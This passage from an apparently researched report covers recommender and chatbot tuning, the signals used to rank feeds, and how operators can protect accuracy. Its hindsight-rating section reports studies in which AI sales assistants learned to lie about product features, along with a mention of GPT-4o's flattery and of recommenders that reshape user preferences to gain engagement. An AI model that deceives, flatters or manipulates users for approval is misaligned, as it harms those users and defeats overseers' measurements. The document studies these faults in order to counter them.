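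The new model is better than Meta's earlier rules of thumb at identifying which videos match people's interests. Viewers agreed with 63.2% of the matches it predicted, compared with 48.3% before. It was right in 71.5% of all its judgements, up from 59.5%. Meta calls this last measure "accuracy", but it doesn't measure whether the videos are true. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were matches, so a rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old method.

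Surveys interrupt people, so operators show few of them and get few answers. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that a short-video platform shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that under 2% of viewers who see it respond, which yields fewer than 100 answers per million views. The team, mostly at the Chinese company Kuaishou, found that in ordinary training, data on clicks and watch time outweighed these answers. They gave the survey its own part of the model, which behavioural data could not overwrite, and trained the main ranking to agree with that part.

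The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. The delay makes the answers better informed, but it excludes people who recognised a bad video at once and skipped it.

**Choosing the question.** An operator can also choose a survey question because it predicts engagement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked viewers how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether people would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time or matched their interests made no detectable difference. Meta nevertheless reports that ranking Reels by predicted interest improved retention. Both results could be right. A single answer may do little to predict whether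 someone returns the next day, even if thousands of better-matched videos make the service more attractive.

The table compares the published tests. The two Facebook tests come from internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

| What entered the ranking | Effect on surveys | Effect on engagement or return | Nearest measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest match, Reels (Meta; over 10 million users) | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Integrity violations −0.34% |
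| Satisfaction, short videos (Li and colleagues; 7 days, two settings) | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | None |
| Intention to return (Bakhshi and colleagues; 14 days) | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.03% | Reported content −1.36% |
| "Worth your time", Facebook political posts (2020; 15 days) | Not reported | Not reported | Views of misinformation −12% |
| Predicted dislike, Facebook (2022) | "Worth your time" +3.3% | Not reported | Viral inflammatory content −8 to −10% |

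The 12% fall in views of misinformation is the only result here that directly concerns falsehood. It is encouraging because the question did not mention truth. It seems to conflict with Cunningham's experience that people often call misinformation worth their time, but both can be true if people say this less often about false posts than about true ones. Facebook measured the effect on political posts for only 15 days, before creators had much time to adapt.

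The rest of the evidence is weaker on accuracy. "Integrity violations" and reported posts can include nudity, spam and abuse, and users don't report falsehoods they believe. The rise in survey scores is also partly circular, because Meta and Li and colleagues measured success with the question they had tuned for. But both engagement and survey scores rose in both tests, so an operator doesn't always have to sacrifice one for the other. Companies may well be more willing to publish tests in which both rose.

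At the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms already surveyed people about single items. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. By the selection arithmetic, using such a prediction to pick the best of 100 items improves the expected answer by 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a perfect prediction. If the answers had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, and the prediction was related to accuracy only through the answers, accuracy would improve by only 0.15 standard deviations.

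The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. "Worth your time" sets such a low bar that most people choose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, and YouTube once used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Operators can try different wordings until one correlates with the outcome they care about. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return visits. Meta, which owns Facebook, could describe either choice as listening to users, so an evaluator should ask which wordings an operator tried and how it chose among them.

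Surveys about single items are more useful for tuning than surveys about the whole service, whose results barely change when the ranking does. In 2018, for example, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a holdout group without it.

Random sampling makes a survey hard to game directly, since creators can't choose who gets the question or ask fans to answer it. Predicted survey answers are easier to game. Meta's survey model uses predicted engagement as an input, so posts that attract the right kind of likes may get a high score before anyone has been surveyed about them.

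### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Some behaviour shows what users value clearly enough to be used in place of a survey. In their 2021 study of Twitter, Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button, assuming that people hardly ever press it on a post they value. They call such a signal an anchor. Anchors are rare, but researchers can use them to estimate how well other actions indicate what users value.

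In the simplest version, people who don't value a post are equally likely to press the button whatever else they did, and people who do value it never press it. Then

share of posts not valued, given an action = button rate after that action / button rate for posts not valued

Suppose people press the button on 1% of all posts they see, and the operator assumes that they don't value half of what they see. The button rate for posts they don't value is then 2%. With invented rates for each action:

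| What the user did | "See less often" rate | Share not valued | Share valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Replied | 0.6% | 30% | 70% |
| Retweeted | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The assumption that half the posts have no value hardly affects the ranking. If only 20% had no value, the three shares in the third column would fall to 16%, 12% and 2%, but their order would stay the same.

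The full method drops the first simplification. It uses a network of probabilities to represent how one action leads to another, such as a click that has to come before a reply, and it can learn that a combination of actions means something different from the sum of its parts. It needs three assumptions:

1. The anchor carries information about value whatever else the user has done.
2. No other recorded action results from the anchor, which is plausible for a button that people press last.
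3. Once someone has pressed the button, the actions that led up to it add no further information about value.

The method also has to estimate how common those earlier actions are on posts that people value and on posts they don't. Milli and colleagues did this by comparing posts Twitter recommended at random with posts its algorithm chose, assuming that the chosen ones were more valuable on average. They warn that this is only a rough guide. If the old algorithm was tuned for clicks, the posts it chose will attract more clicks for reasons other than value, and the new measure will keep some of the old target's bias.

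Facebook's 2022 test suggests that negative buttons are informative even though people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Ranking by predicted dislike made posts seem more worthwhile and raised by 3.9% the share of posts that people said helped them understand political issues. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. One found that making controls more visible could increase their use up to tenfold.

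Buttons are easier to game than surveys because anyone can press one at will. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or cause. Platforms have responded by capping the effect of these signals and giving less weight to users they don't trust. If the anchor is rare, an organised group could still change what the model infers about a topic with a few thousand hostile presses.

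The anchor also determines what "value" means. People who enjoy a false post have no reason to ask for fewer like it, so with this anchor the method treats the post as valuable. An operator that cares about accuracy would need an anchor that depends on accuracy, such as a fact-checker's verdict.

### Asking people what a feed should contain

A feed can rank posts by what people say they want instead of inferring their preferences. When researchers did this in the 2023 Twitter audit, the feed became less angry but more one-sided.

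Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the reasons people give for such choices. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but reacted to both about equally.

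In follow-up interviews, twenty participants each picked from 15 posts to build a feed for an invented person, and explained their choices. The person was a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by the posts' original engagement did. They also mixed political viewpoints about as much, which is a more hopeful result than the one from Twitter. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random selections from the same posts did.

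The study is better evidence of what young people think a feed should contain than of what they would choose for themselves. Participants were designing a feed for somebody else, and it is easier to want a stranger to read fact-checks than to read them yourself. Kim and colleagues chose this set-up partly to reduce the pressure on people to present themselves well. They interviewed only people who had reacted to an unreliable post and then gave that category one coin or none. Sharing ten coins equally among eight posts gives 1.25 each, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection. By this test, 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed a gap between their reactions and their coins. The study also rated the reliability of sources, not whether each post was true.

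One participant said that after they liked a single conspiracy post, their feed filled up with similar ones. Tuning for stated preferences could prevent that mistake, but it can't help with false posts that people want because they believe them.

### Signals for trust and accuracy

A platform could try to measure accuracy directly, by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons or rewarding users whose posts turn out to be true. A trust button measures whether people believe a claim, so a persuasive falsehood also scores well. Whether the button helps depends on whether people can verify the claim when they press it, which is the first question in the checklist. Rewarding users for being right requires someone else to verify their posts.

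Platforms can make user judgements more informative by giving an item credit only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, a design known as bridging. X uses it for Community Notes, in which users write corrections and vote on one another's. Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2022, when the system was called Birdwatch, in which Twitter's staff found that notes with this kind of support were rated more helpful and did better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 also found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality.

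Bridging makes the system harder to game, since a crowd from one side can't push an item up by itself. It would have to persuade its opponents or run fake accounts that pass for them. Bridging doesn't protect against errors that both sides share, and it may fail to promote a true claim that one side dislikes.

YouTube uses trained human evaluators instead of ordinary viewers to judge channels and videos. They follow published guidelines, and YouTube also consults experts, such as doctors on health. The evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, what expertise the subject requires, and what reputation the speaker and channel have. YouTube trains a model on their ratings so that it can apply similar judgements across the whole site. It then promotes authoritative videos on news and information, and demotes what it calls borderline content, which includes misinformation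 that doesn't quite break its rules.

After YouTube began these demotions in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. None of the survey-based rankings had nearly as large an effect. But YouTube uses its own system to classify videos as borderline, so the figure leaves out false videos that the system misses. An independent audit would have to check a random sample of recommended videos.

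In the 2020 election experiment, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Losing a similar quality signal may explain the increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ranking replaced by the chronological feed included measures of quality as well as engagement.

Evaluators are expensive and can be wrong or biased, and rating channels by reputation can penalise an unknown person who is right. Creators can also imitate the look of authority. But approval alone can't raise the rating, so this kind of signal is the most likely to counter a popular falsehood.

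### Waiting until people know the outcome

In *Machine Bullshit*, the sales assistants learned to claim that products had features they lacked, because customers rated the assistants before finding out what they had bought. In *RLHS*, some of the same researchers (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collecting the rating afterwards would fix this. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

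Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. The study scores the customer's real benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1. If the assistant falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, the customer may be 90% sure that it does.

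| Assistant's answer | Benefit the customer expects | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" (false) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
| "None of them has 8K" (true) | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating rewards the lie, and a later one rewards the truth.

Waiting for real outcomes takes time and can hurt people, so in training a language model simulates what happens after the purchase. Even if the simulation wrongly gives the television 8K 20% of the time, the lie scores an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is still worse than the truth. The simulation would have to be wrong more than half the time for the lie to score higher. The model must not be shown the assistant's sales talk when it simulates the outcome, so that the assistant can't improve its score by being more persuasive.

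In the simulated shop, training on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction while their real benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when assistants recommended restaurants or advised on online courses.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, with ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product.

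| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (at best 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on A/B tests. Customers rated the two assistants equally good at the end of the conversation, but the first assistant's customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. OpenAI's launch test of GPT-4o also measured approval at that early point.

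The gap is large, but it comes from only ten scenarios, and the shoppers weren't spending their own money. The hindsight version also did a little better outside shopping, scoring 0.50 on a standard set of tests for invented information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

An assistant can still exploit hindsight ratings. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not penalise an assistant for talking them out of a good purchase. An assistant tuned only to avoid regret might do this often, much as the booking assistant in an earlier simulation learned to discourage travel. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator sees all the facts afterwards, which should fix this problem.

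The larger limit is that the outcome has to become visible. A missing 8K screen is obvious once the television arrives, but the buyer of a useless supplement may never find out that it doesn't work. The simulation has the same weakness, since it is reliable only where the developer has reliable facts to put into it. In the shop, those facts were in a table of product features, but there may be no such table for a question about politics or a rare illness.

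An advertising platform could apply the same idea without a simulation by counting a sale only after the return period has passed. Its system would then have fewer sales to learn from and would receive the data much later. Dishonest sellers would also have a reason to make returns difficult.

### Offering a mixture

An operator can also raise user value without measuring it by changing which items it offers together. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items per visit. Popular items are moderately good for everyone, with a value of 1. Niche items suit very few people. If 1% of users love them, each of those users gets a value of 99 and everyone else gets −1, so the average is zero. The model adds some random variation to these values, and the user takes the better item or leaves.

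| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which the user takes something | 84% | 76% |
| Average value per visit | 1.86 | 2.38 |

A system tuned for engagement always shows two popular items, so it never identifies the users who love niche ones. Besbes and colleagues propose starting with a mix of popular and niche items and watching what each person picks. If those choices make it less likely than at the start that the person loves niche items, the system switches to popular ones. Most users therefore see the mix only briefly, and they can still choose a popular item while they do.

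The loss depends on how much weight the platform gives future visits. The discount factor in the table is the weight of each visit relative to the one before. The figures assume that enthusiasts are very rare.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

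The gain of more than 50% depends heavily on how the model defines niche items. The rarer the enthusiasts are, the more each one benefits, so their combined gain stays about the same whether they make up 1% of users or 0.1%. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a different spread of values, which the platform did not know in advance. The exact gains varied, but showing only popular items still greatly reduced the value users got while adding very little engagement. Meta reports that its interest survey led Reels to show more niche videos while engagement rose, which fits the theory but doesn't test the mixed slate.

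This method introduces no new score for creators to inflate. But it relies on people knowing what an item is worth to them, and it would count someone who loves flat-earth videos as an enthusiast the system had served well. The operator would still have to screen niche items for accuracy before including them in the mixture.

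## Limiting the tuning and checking the result

An operator that keeps clicks or ratings as its target can still limit what the tuning does. It can lower the scores of poor items or exclude them, favour items that appeal to people who usually disagree, or penalise a system for changing what its users want. Any of these may fail, and the usual check, a short A/B test, has sometimes favoured changes that made a product worse.

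### Demoting clickbait

A demotion reduces an item's score according to how likely the item is to have a fault:

score = predicted engagement × (1 − d × P(clickbait))

A ranking system can demote clickbait by multiplying a headline's predicted click rate by 1 − d × P(clickbait), where a classifier estimates P(clickbait) and the operator chooses d, the strength of the penalty. Suppose an accurate headline has a predicted click rate of 3.0% and a 10% chance of being clickbait, while an exaggerated one has a click rate of 5.2% and a 90% chance. With d at 0.6, the accurate headline scores 2.82 and the exaggerated one 2.39. But a more exaggerated headline with a click rate of 8% and the same 90% chance would score 3.68 and rank first, so the penalty reduces the benefit of clickbait but doesn't always keep it below accurate headlines.

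According to Cunningham, Facebook demotes posts that beg for reactions, links to pages stuffed with ads, copied material, and headlines that withhold or exaggerate information. Of these, only exaggeration directly concerns accuracy. Experiments confirmed that most of these demotions raised long-run retention. In the Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier, activity initially fell by no more than about 0.5%. Neither experiment shows how many false claims the demotion removed.

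In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, according to a company statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Two other platforms at their workshop also ranked political and health posts by different rules from other posts. Ignoring predicted comments and shares reduces the reward for starting an argument, but a false post can still rise through clicks and likes.

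### Requiring a minimum accuracy score

With an accuracy floor, an item can compete for approval only if its accuracy score is above a minimum, so no amount of appeal can make up for a failing score. By contrast, the fraudster in the earlier ad auction could overcome a 25-cent penalty by bidding a little more, and Meta's penalty bids have the same weakness.

The selection model from earlier gives a rough idea of the benefit and the drawback. It had 100 candidates, a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for appeal, and a correlation of −0.6 between them. Suppose the operator now removes every candidate that scores below average for accuracy, then picks the most approved of the rest.

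| Rule | Expected quality of the winner | Expected approval of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | −0.31 | 4.04 |
| Floor, using a perfect accuracy score | +0.70 | 3.45 |
| Floor, using a score with a correlation of 0.5 to accuracy | +0.16 | 3.54 |

With a perfect accuracy score, the floor lowers the winner's approval by 15% and turns a loss of accuracy into a gain. Even the mediocre score prevents a loss, as long as its errors are unrelated to appeal. If the classifier overrates the accuracy of items that sound confident, the floor will let through many of the items it should stop.

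The closest field test is one part of *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the 2024 experiment that re-ranked people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For 1,444 participants, the researchers added news from 95 outlets that outside experts had rated as credible, bringing news to as much as 15% of the feed. The researchers screened only the added posts, and only by source. Affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party and hostility towards the other, fell by 0.044 standard deviations. However, participants rated their experiences on the platforms slightly lower, and their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

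Floors are hardest to apply to new claims, which nobody has checked yet. An operator that holds them back will delay true reports along with false ones. For a chat assistant, a judge model can serve as the floor by removing bad conversations before training. But an earlier simulation showed that the assistant may then learn a fault the judge misses. Telling a model to be truthful doesn't create a floor, because nothing blocks an untruthful answer.

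### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging, or rewarding approval from people who usually disagree, can also rank a whole feed. One simple method is to score each post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less. In this invented example, the two groups are the same size:

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan post | 60% | 6% | 33% | 6% |
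| Bridging post | 28% | 24% | 26% | 24% |

Ranking by the lower figure instead of the average moves the bridging post above the partisan one. Operators can apply the same principle to disapproval. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook could identify accounts that posted low-quality material by adding up each account's negative reactions from diverse users.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested several versions over six months. In the one closest to the method above, a language model predicted which political posts both average Republicans and average Democrats would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging", and these replaced other political posts. People spent less time on X, with no significant change on Facebook or Reddit. Their affective polarisation did not fall significantly. Real votes might give a different result from the model's predictions.

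Another version promoted posts whose language showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced affective polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly lowering people's ratings of their experiences. A version that only promoted constructive language had no significant effect, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

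Averaged over all five versions of the feed, including the one with added news, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Average active time changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rising by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on computers, and according to the paper, the effects would probably be larger if a platform applied these changes to everyone. None of these results measures accuracy, and news knowledge, the only related outcome, did not change.

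Few platforms use bridging to rank whole feeds. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls the deployment of bridging limited and points to features like Community Notes. The institute itself gives two smaller examples. Sparkable, a non-profit social platform, promotes posts rated highly by people who disagreed on other topics. In 2023, the video site Dailymotion announced a feed that adds videos with a strong or different opinion on a subject the viewer likes. This feed exposes people to disagreement but doesn't require both sides to approve, so it offers less protection against one-sided falsehoods.

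### Penalising shifts in preferences

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over many visits can raise its score by changing people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a penalty for this. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then compare the predicted preferences with two standards: the preferences each user started with, and those the user would have developed by seeing items at random, which they call natural shifts. The recommender maximises the sum of three terms:

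objective = value to current preferences + value to starting preferences + value to natural preferences

All three terms score the same items. An item that appeals to users only after the system has changed them does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

They tested the method on simulated users. The table compares a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the next choice, with two that plan ahead.

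| | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value to starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value to natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender won the most engagement by steering users towards items their original selves would not have valued. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as slight. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on their learned model of users, as a real platform would have to, the reduction was 14%.

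This is evidence that the method can work, but not that real platforms need it or would benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. Their learned model also overestimated the total score of the unpenalised recommender they had trained on it, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, though it still ranked the penalised one higher.

The penalty could work against accuracy. Suppose someone starts out liking flat-earth videos, and good astronomy videos change their mind. The method would penalize the recommender for showing the astronomy videos, because the person's preferences moved away from where they started. It discourages changes in preferences whether they leave people better or worse informed.

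### Why short tests mislead

In an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were more useful by comparison. Bing's executives wanted more queries and more revenue per search, so a launch rule based on those goals would have favoured the bug.

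Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's launch criterion because satisfied people come back more often. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users in a test can't measure success because the experimenters set it. Queries per session are ambiguous, since they may rise because people can't find an answer or fall because people gave up.

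Suppose 1,000 users average five sessions a month and two queries per session, for a total of 10,000 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.2, and a short test shows 11,000 queries. If frustrated users later cut back to 4.4 sessions, the total falls to 9,680. Counting sessions would catch such a bug, but GPT-4o's flattery did not show up in return visits.

People gradually learn to ignore ads if the ones they see are poor, and to pay attention if they are good. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search-ads team separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change. Two groups saw different ads for about three months, then the same ads. Any difference in how often they clicked after that had to come from what they had learned.

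That design gives no answer until the end, so they added a faster one. Each day they showed the new ads to a fresh random set of people who normally saw the old ones, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so the difference again measured learning. Across ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. A simple formula for the total effect on clicks is

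change after t days = (1 + s) × (1 − L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))) − 1

Here s is the immediate gain, L is the share of their willingness to click that people eventually lose, and τ sets how slowly they learn. Suppose showing more ads raises clicks by 10% at once, people eventually lose 12% of their willingness to click, and τ is 60 days. Clicks are up about 7% after two weeks, down 0.3% after three months and down 3.2% in the end, so a company relying on a two-week test would adopt a change that loses money.

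Google acted on its results by changing its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking, and later by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, though their post gives no revenue figures.

A victim who hasn't yet discovered a fraud has no reason to trust ads less, so this study can't show whether people learn to avoid deceptive ads. But its design could be useful for studying chat assistants. Two groups could use different versions of an assistant for three months, then both use the same one. Researchers could then test whether people who had used the more flattering version were worse at spotting the shared version's mistakes.

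### Holdouts

A platform may make dozens or hundreds of ranking changes a year, each with an effect too small for its own test to detect. A holdout measures their combined effect by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version.

Several large companies have run holdouts. Dmitriev (2016), in a talk on Microsoft's experiments, described a Bing holdout that contained 10% of eligible users and changed once a year. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes research based on the holdout group in Facebook's nine-year experiment on ads. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The Facebook group without quality penalties is known from leaked documents and a journalist's book.

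It is much harder to establish who runs holdouts now. Moehring and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most go undisclosed, and the examples above are occasional disclosures, not regular reports. Their recommendations would change that:

| Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run holdouts continuously, for at least 12 months each | To catch slow effects |
| Freeze the old version, except for changes made only to prevent direct and immediate harm | To keep the comparison clean without leaving people in danger |
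| Publish retention after 1, 6 and 12 months, user surveys, and measures of harm or benefit | To reward operators for long-term results |
| Have an independent auditor check both versions and both groups every year | To stop an operator from letting the old version decay, which would make the new one look good |
| Match the holdout to the user base, then add extra minors and very heavy users | To detect harm to people at higher risk |

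The operator chooses the measures of harm, so it could follow every recommendation on the list without checking whether any claims are accurate. An evaluator should ask for fact-checks of outputs sampled at random from both groups on the same dates.

Holdouts also have limits that no audit can remove. They show the combined effect of a year's changes but not which changes caused it. On a feed, the holdout group still sees posts that creators wrote to suit the new ranking. A chat model frozen for a year lacks information about recent events, so a fair comparison uses only questions whose answers haven't changed.

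### How many outputs to check

Deceptive outputs are often rare, so a test needs many outputs to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Suppose the rate rises from 0.91% to 1.43%, roughly the change El and Zou found in Qwen's sales pitches after rejection fine-tuning. Then n = 7.85 × (0.00902 + 0.01410) / 0.0052², or about 6,700 outputs in each group. El and Zou checked about 1,024, which gives about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise of that size.

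Small changes to the assumptions can make the test much larger:

| Situation | Outputs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, perfect checker | 6,700 |
| Rise half as large, to 1.17% | 24,000 |
| Original rise, but the checker misses 20% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones | 17,600 |

An evaluator can reduce the work by testing situations where the system is likely to deceive users. The sales assistant's false claims about missing features rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, and about ten questions per version would usually reveal a rise that large. The larger random sample is still needed to measure how often real users encounter the fault.

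### A release procedure

1. **Choose an accuracy measure that the tuning never sees.** The best choice is usually for fact-checkers to judge a random sample of outputs. The developer must keep their verdicts out of the training reward and must not use them to pick among candidate versions. If it has already picked a version by its accuracy score, the final check needs fresh questions. A judge model that filtered the training data is also a poor final check, because the faults that survived are the ones it tends to miss.

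2. **Set a limit before seeing the results.** Bing (2013) describes a test of extra links inside ads, a feature worth tens of millions of dollars. The rule was that revenue per user had to rise without harming the main measures of user engagement. Revenue rose but the user measures got worse, so the feature as tested failed. Accuracy needs a limit of the same kind, and OpenAI's promise to let reliability problems block a launch would be easier to enforce with a number attached. Suppose the limit is a rise of 0.5 percentage points in deceptive outputs, from a base of 0.91%. With 1,024 outputs per version and no observed difference, the 95% confidence interval still includes a rise of 0.8 points, so the version hasn't passed. With 6,700 it extends only to 0.3 points, and the version passes.

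3. **Compare before and after.** As in the earlier tests, the "before" version should predate the approval signal, and both versions should get the same inputs. For a live experiment, Kohavi and colleagues recommend first giving two groups the same version. About 5% of such comparisons should show a significant difference by chance, and a much higher rate means that the test itself is faulty. They also warn against extending a trend from the first few days, and report that for several of Bing's key measures, running a test longer did not make the result more precise. The operator may need more users instead of more weeks.

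4. **Look at vulnerable groups separately.** Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. If vulnerable people make up 2% of users, a random sample would need 335,000 outputs to include 6,700 of theirs, so the evaluator should sample this group directly. It should also include the people who already see the most bad content. YouTube researchers used this approach when they adjusted recommendations to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users. Testing many groups will produce some false alarms, which the evaluator can check with a fresh sample.

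5. **Keep a holdout after release.** Fact-checkers should apply the same accuracy measure to both groups after 1, 6 and 12 months, without knowing which version produced each output. The operator should decide in advance how large a fall in accuracy would make it withdraw the new version, because by then users and revenue may depend on it.

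## Laws and court orders

Operators can ignore the fixes described so far unless a law or court order requires them. Most rules for feeds address compulsive use, while the main rules for advertising address whether claims are true.

| Rule or order | What it requires | Does it concern accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU feed option | A version of the feed without profiling | No |
| EU risk duties | Large platforms must assess and reduce certain risks | In part |
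| California's SB 976 | Parental consent before a minor gets a personalised feed | No |
| New Mexico order against Meta | Time limit, warnings and chatbot restrictions for minors | Not directly |
| Meta's settlement with 47 states | Time limits and an optional non-personalised feed for minors | Only Meta's statements about safety |
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | No deceptive claims in commerce | Yes |
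| Advertiser checks and loss-sharing | Platforms must identify advertisers or pay for some fraud | Indirectly |
| California's companion chatbot law | Disclosure that the companion is an AI, and safeguards | Barely |

### Europe's rules for feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling (processing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests). That version can still be tuned for engagement. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, and a list of the most-watched videos can favour clickbait even if it uses no data about the viewer.

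The option also affects only people who choose it, and most platforms at the workshop described earlier said that only a few per cent of users use such controls. Suppose false posts make up 1% of the default feed and 1.5% of the optional one. If 3% of users switch, the average share of false posts across users rises by 0.015 percentage points. If the law made the optional feed the default and 90% of users kept it, the average would rise by 0.45 points. Design also matters, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one.

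Accuracy would not necessarily improve if more people switched to a chronological feed. In the 2020 election experiment, that feed increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources.

Articles 34 and 35 also require large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and users' wellbeing, among other things. False posts can contribute to these risks even though they are not illegal in themselves. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok add effective screen-time breaks and change the recommender. If the final decision confirms the breach, the Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

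An earlier case dealt more directly with accuracy. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" mark without X meaningfully checking who they were. The decision did not address how X ranks posts.

### SB 976 and the free-speech objection

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) requires platforms to get verifiable parental consent before they send a minor an "addictive feed", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. For minors, personalisation is off by default, and the default feed is limited to one hour a day. By 2027 operators must also assess whether each user is a minor.

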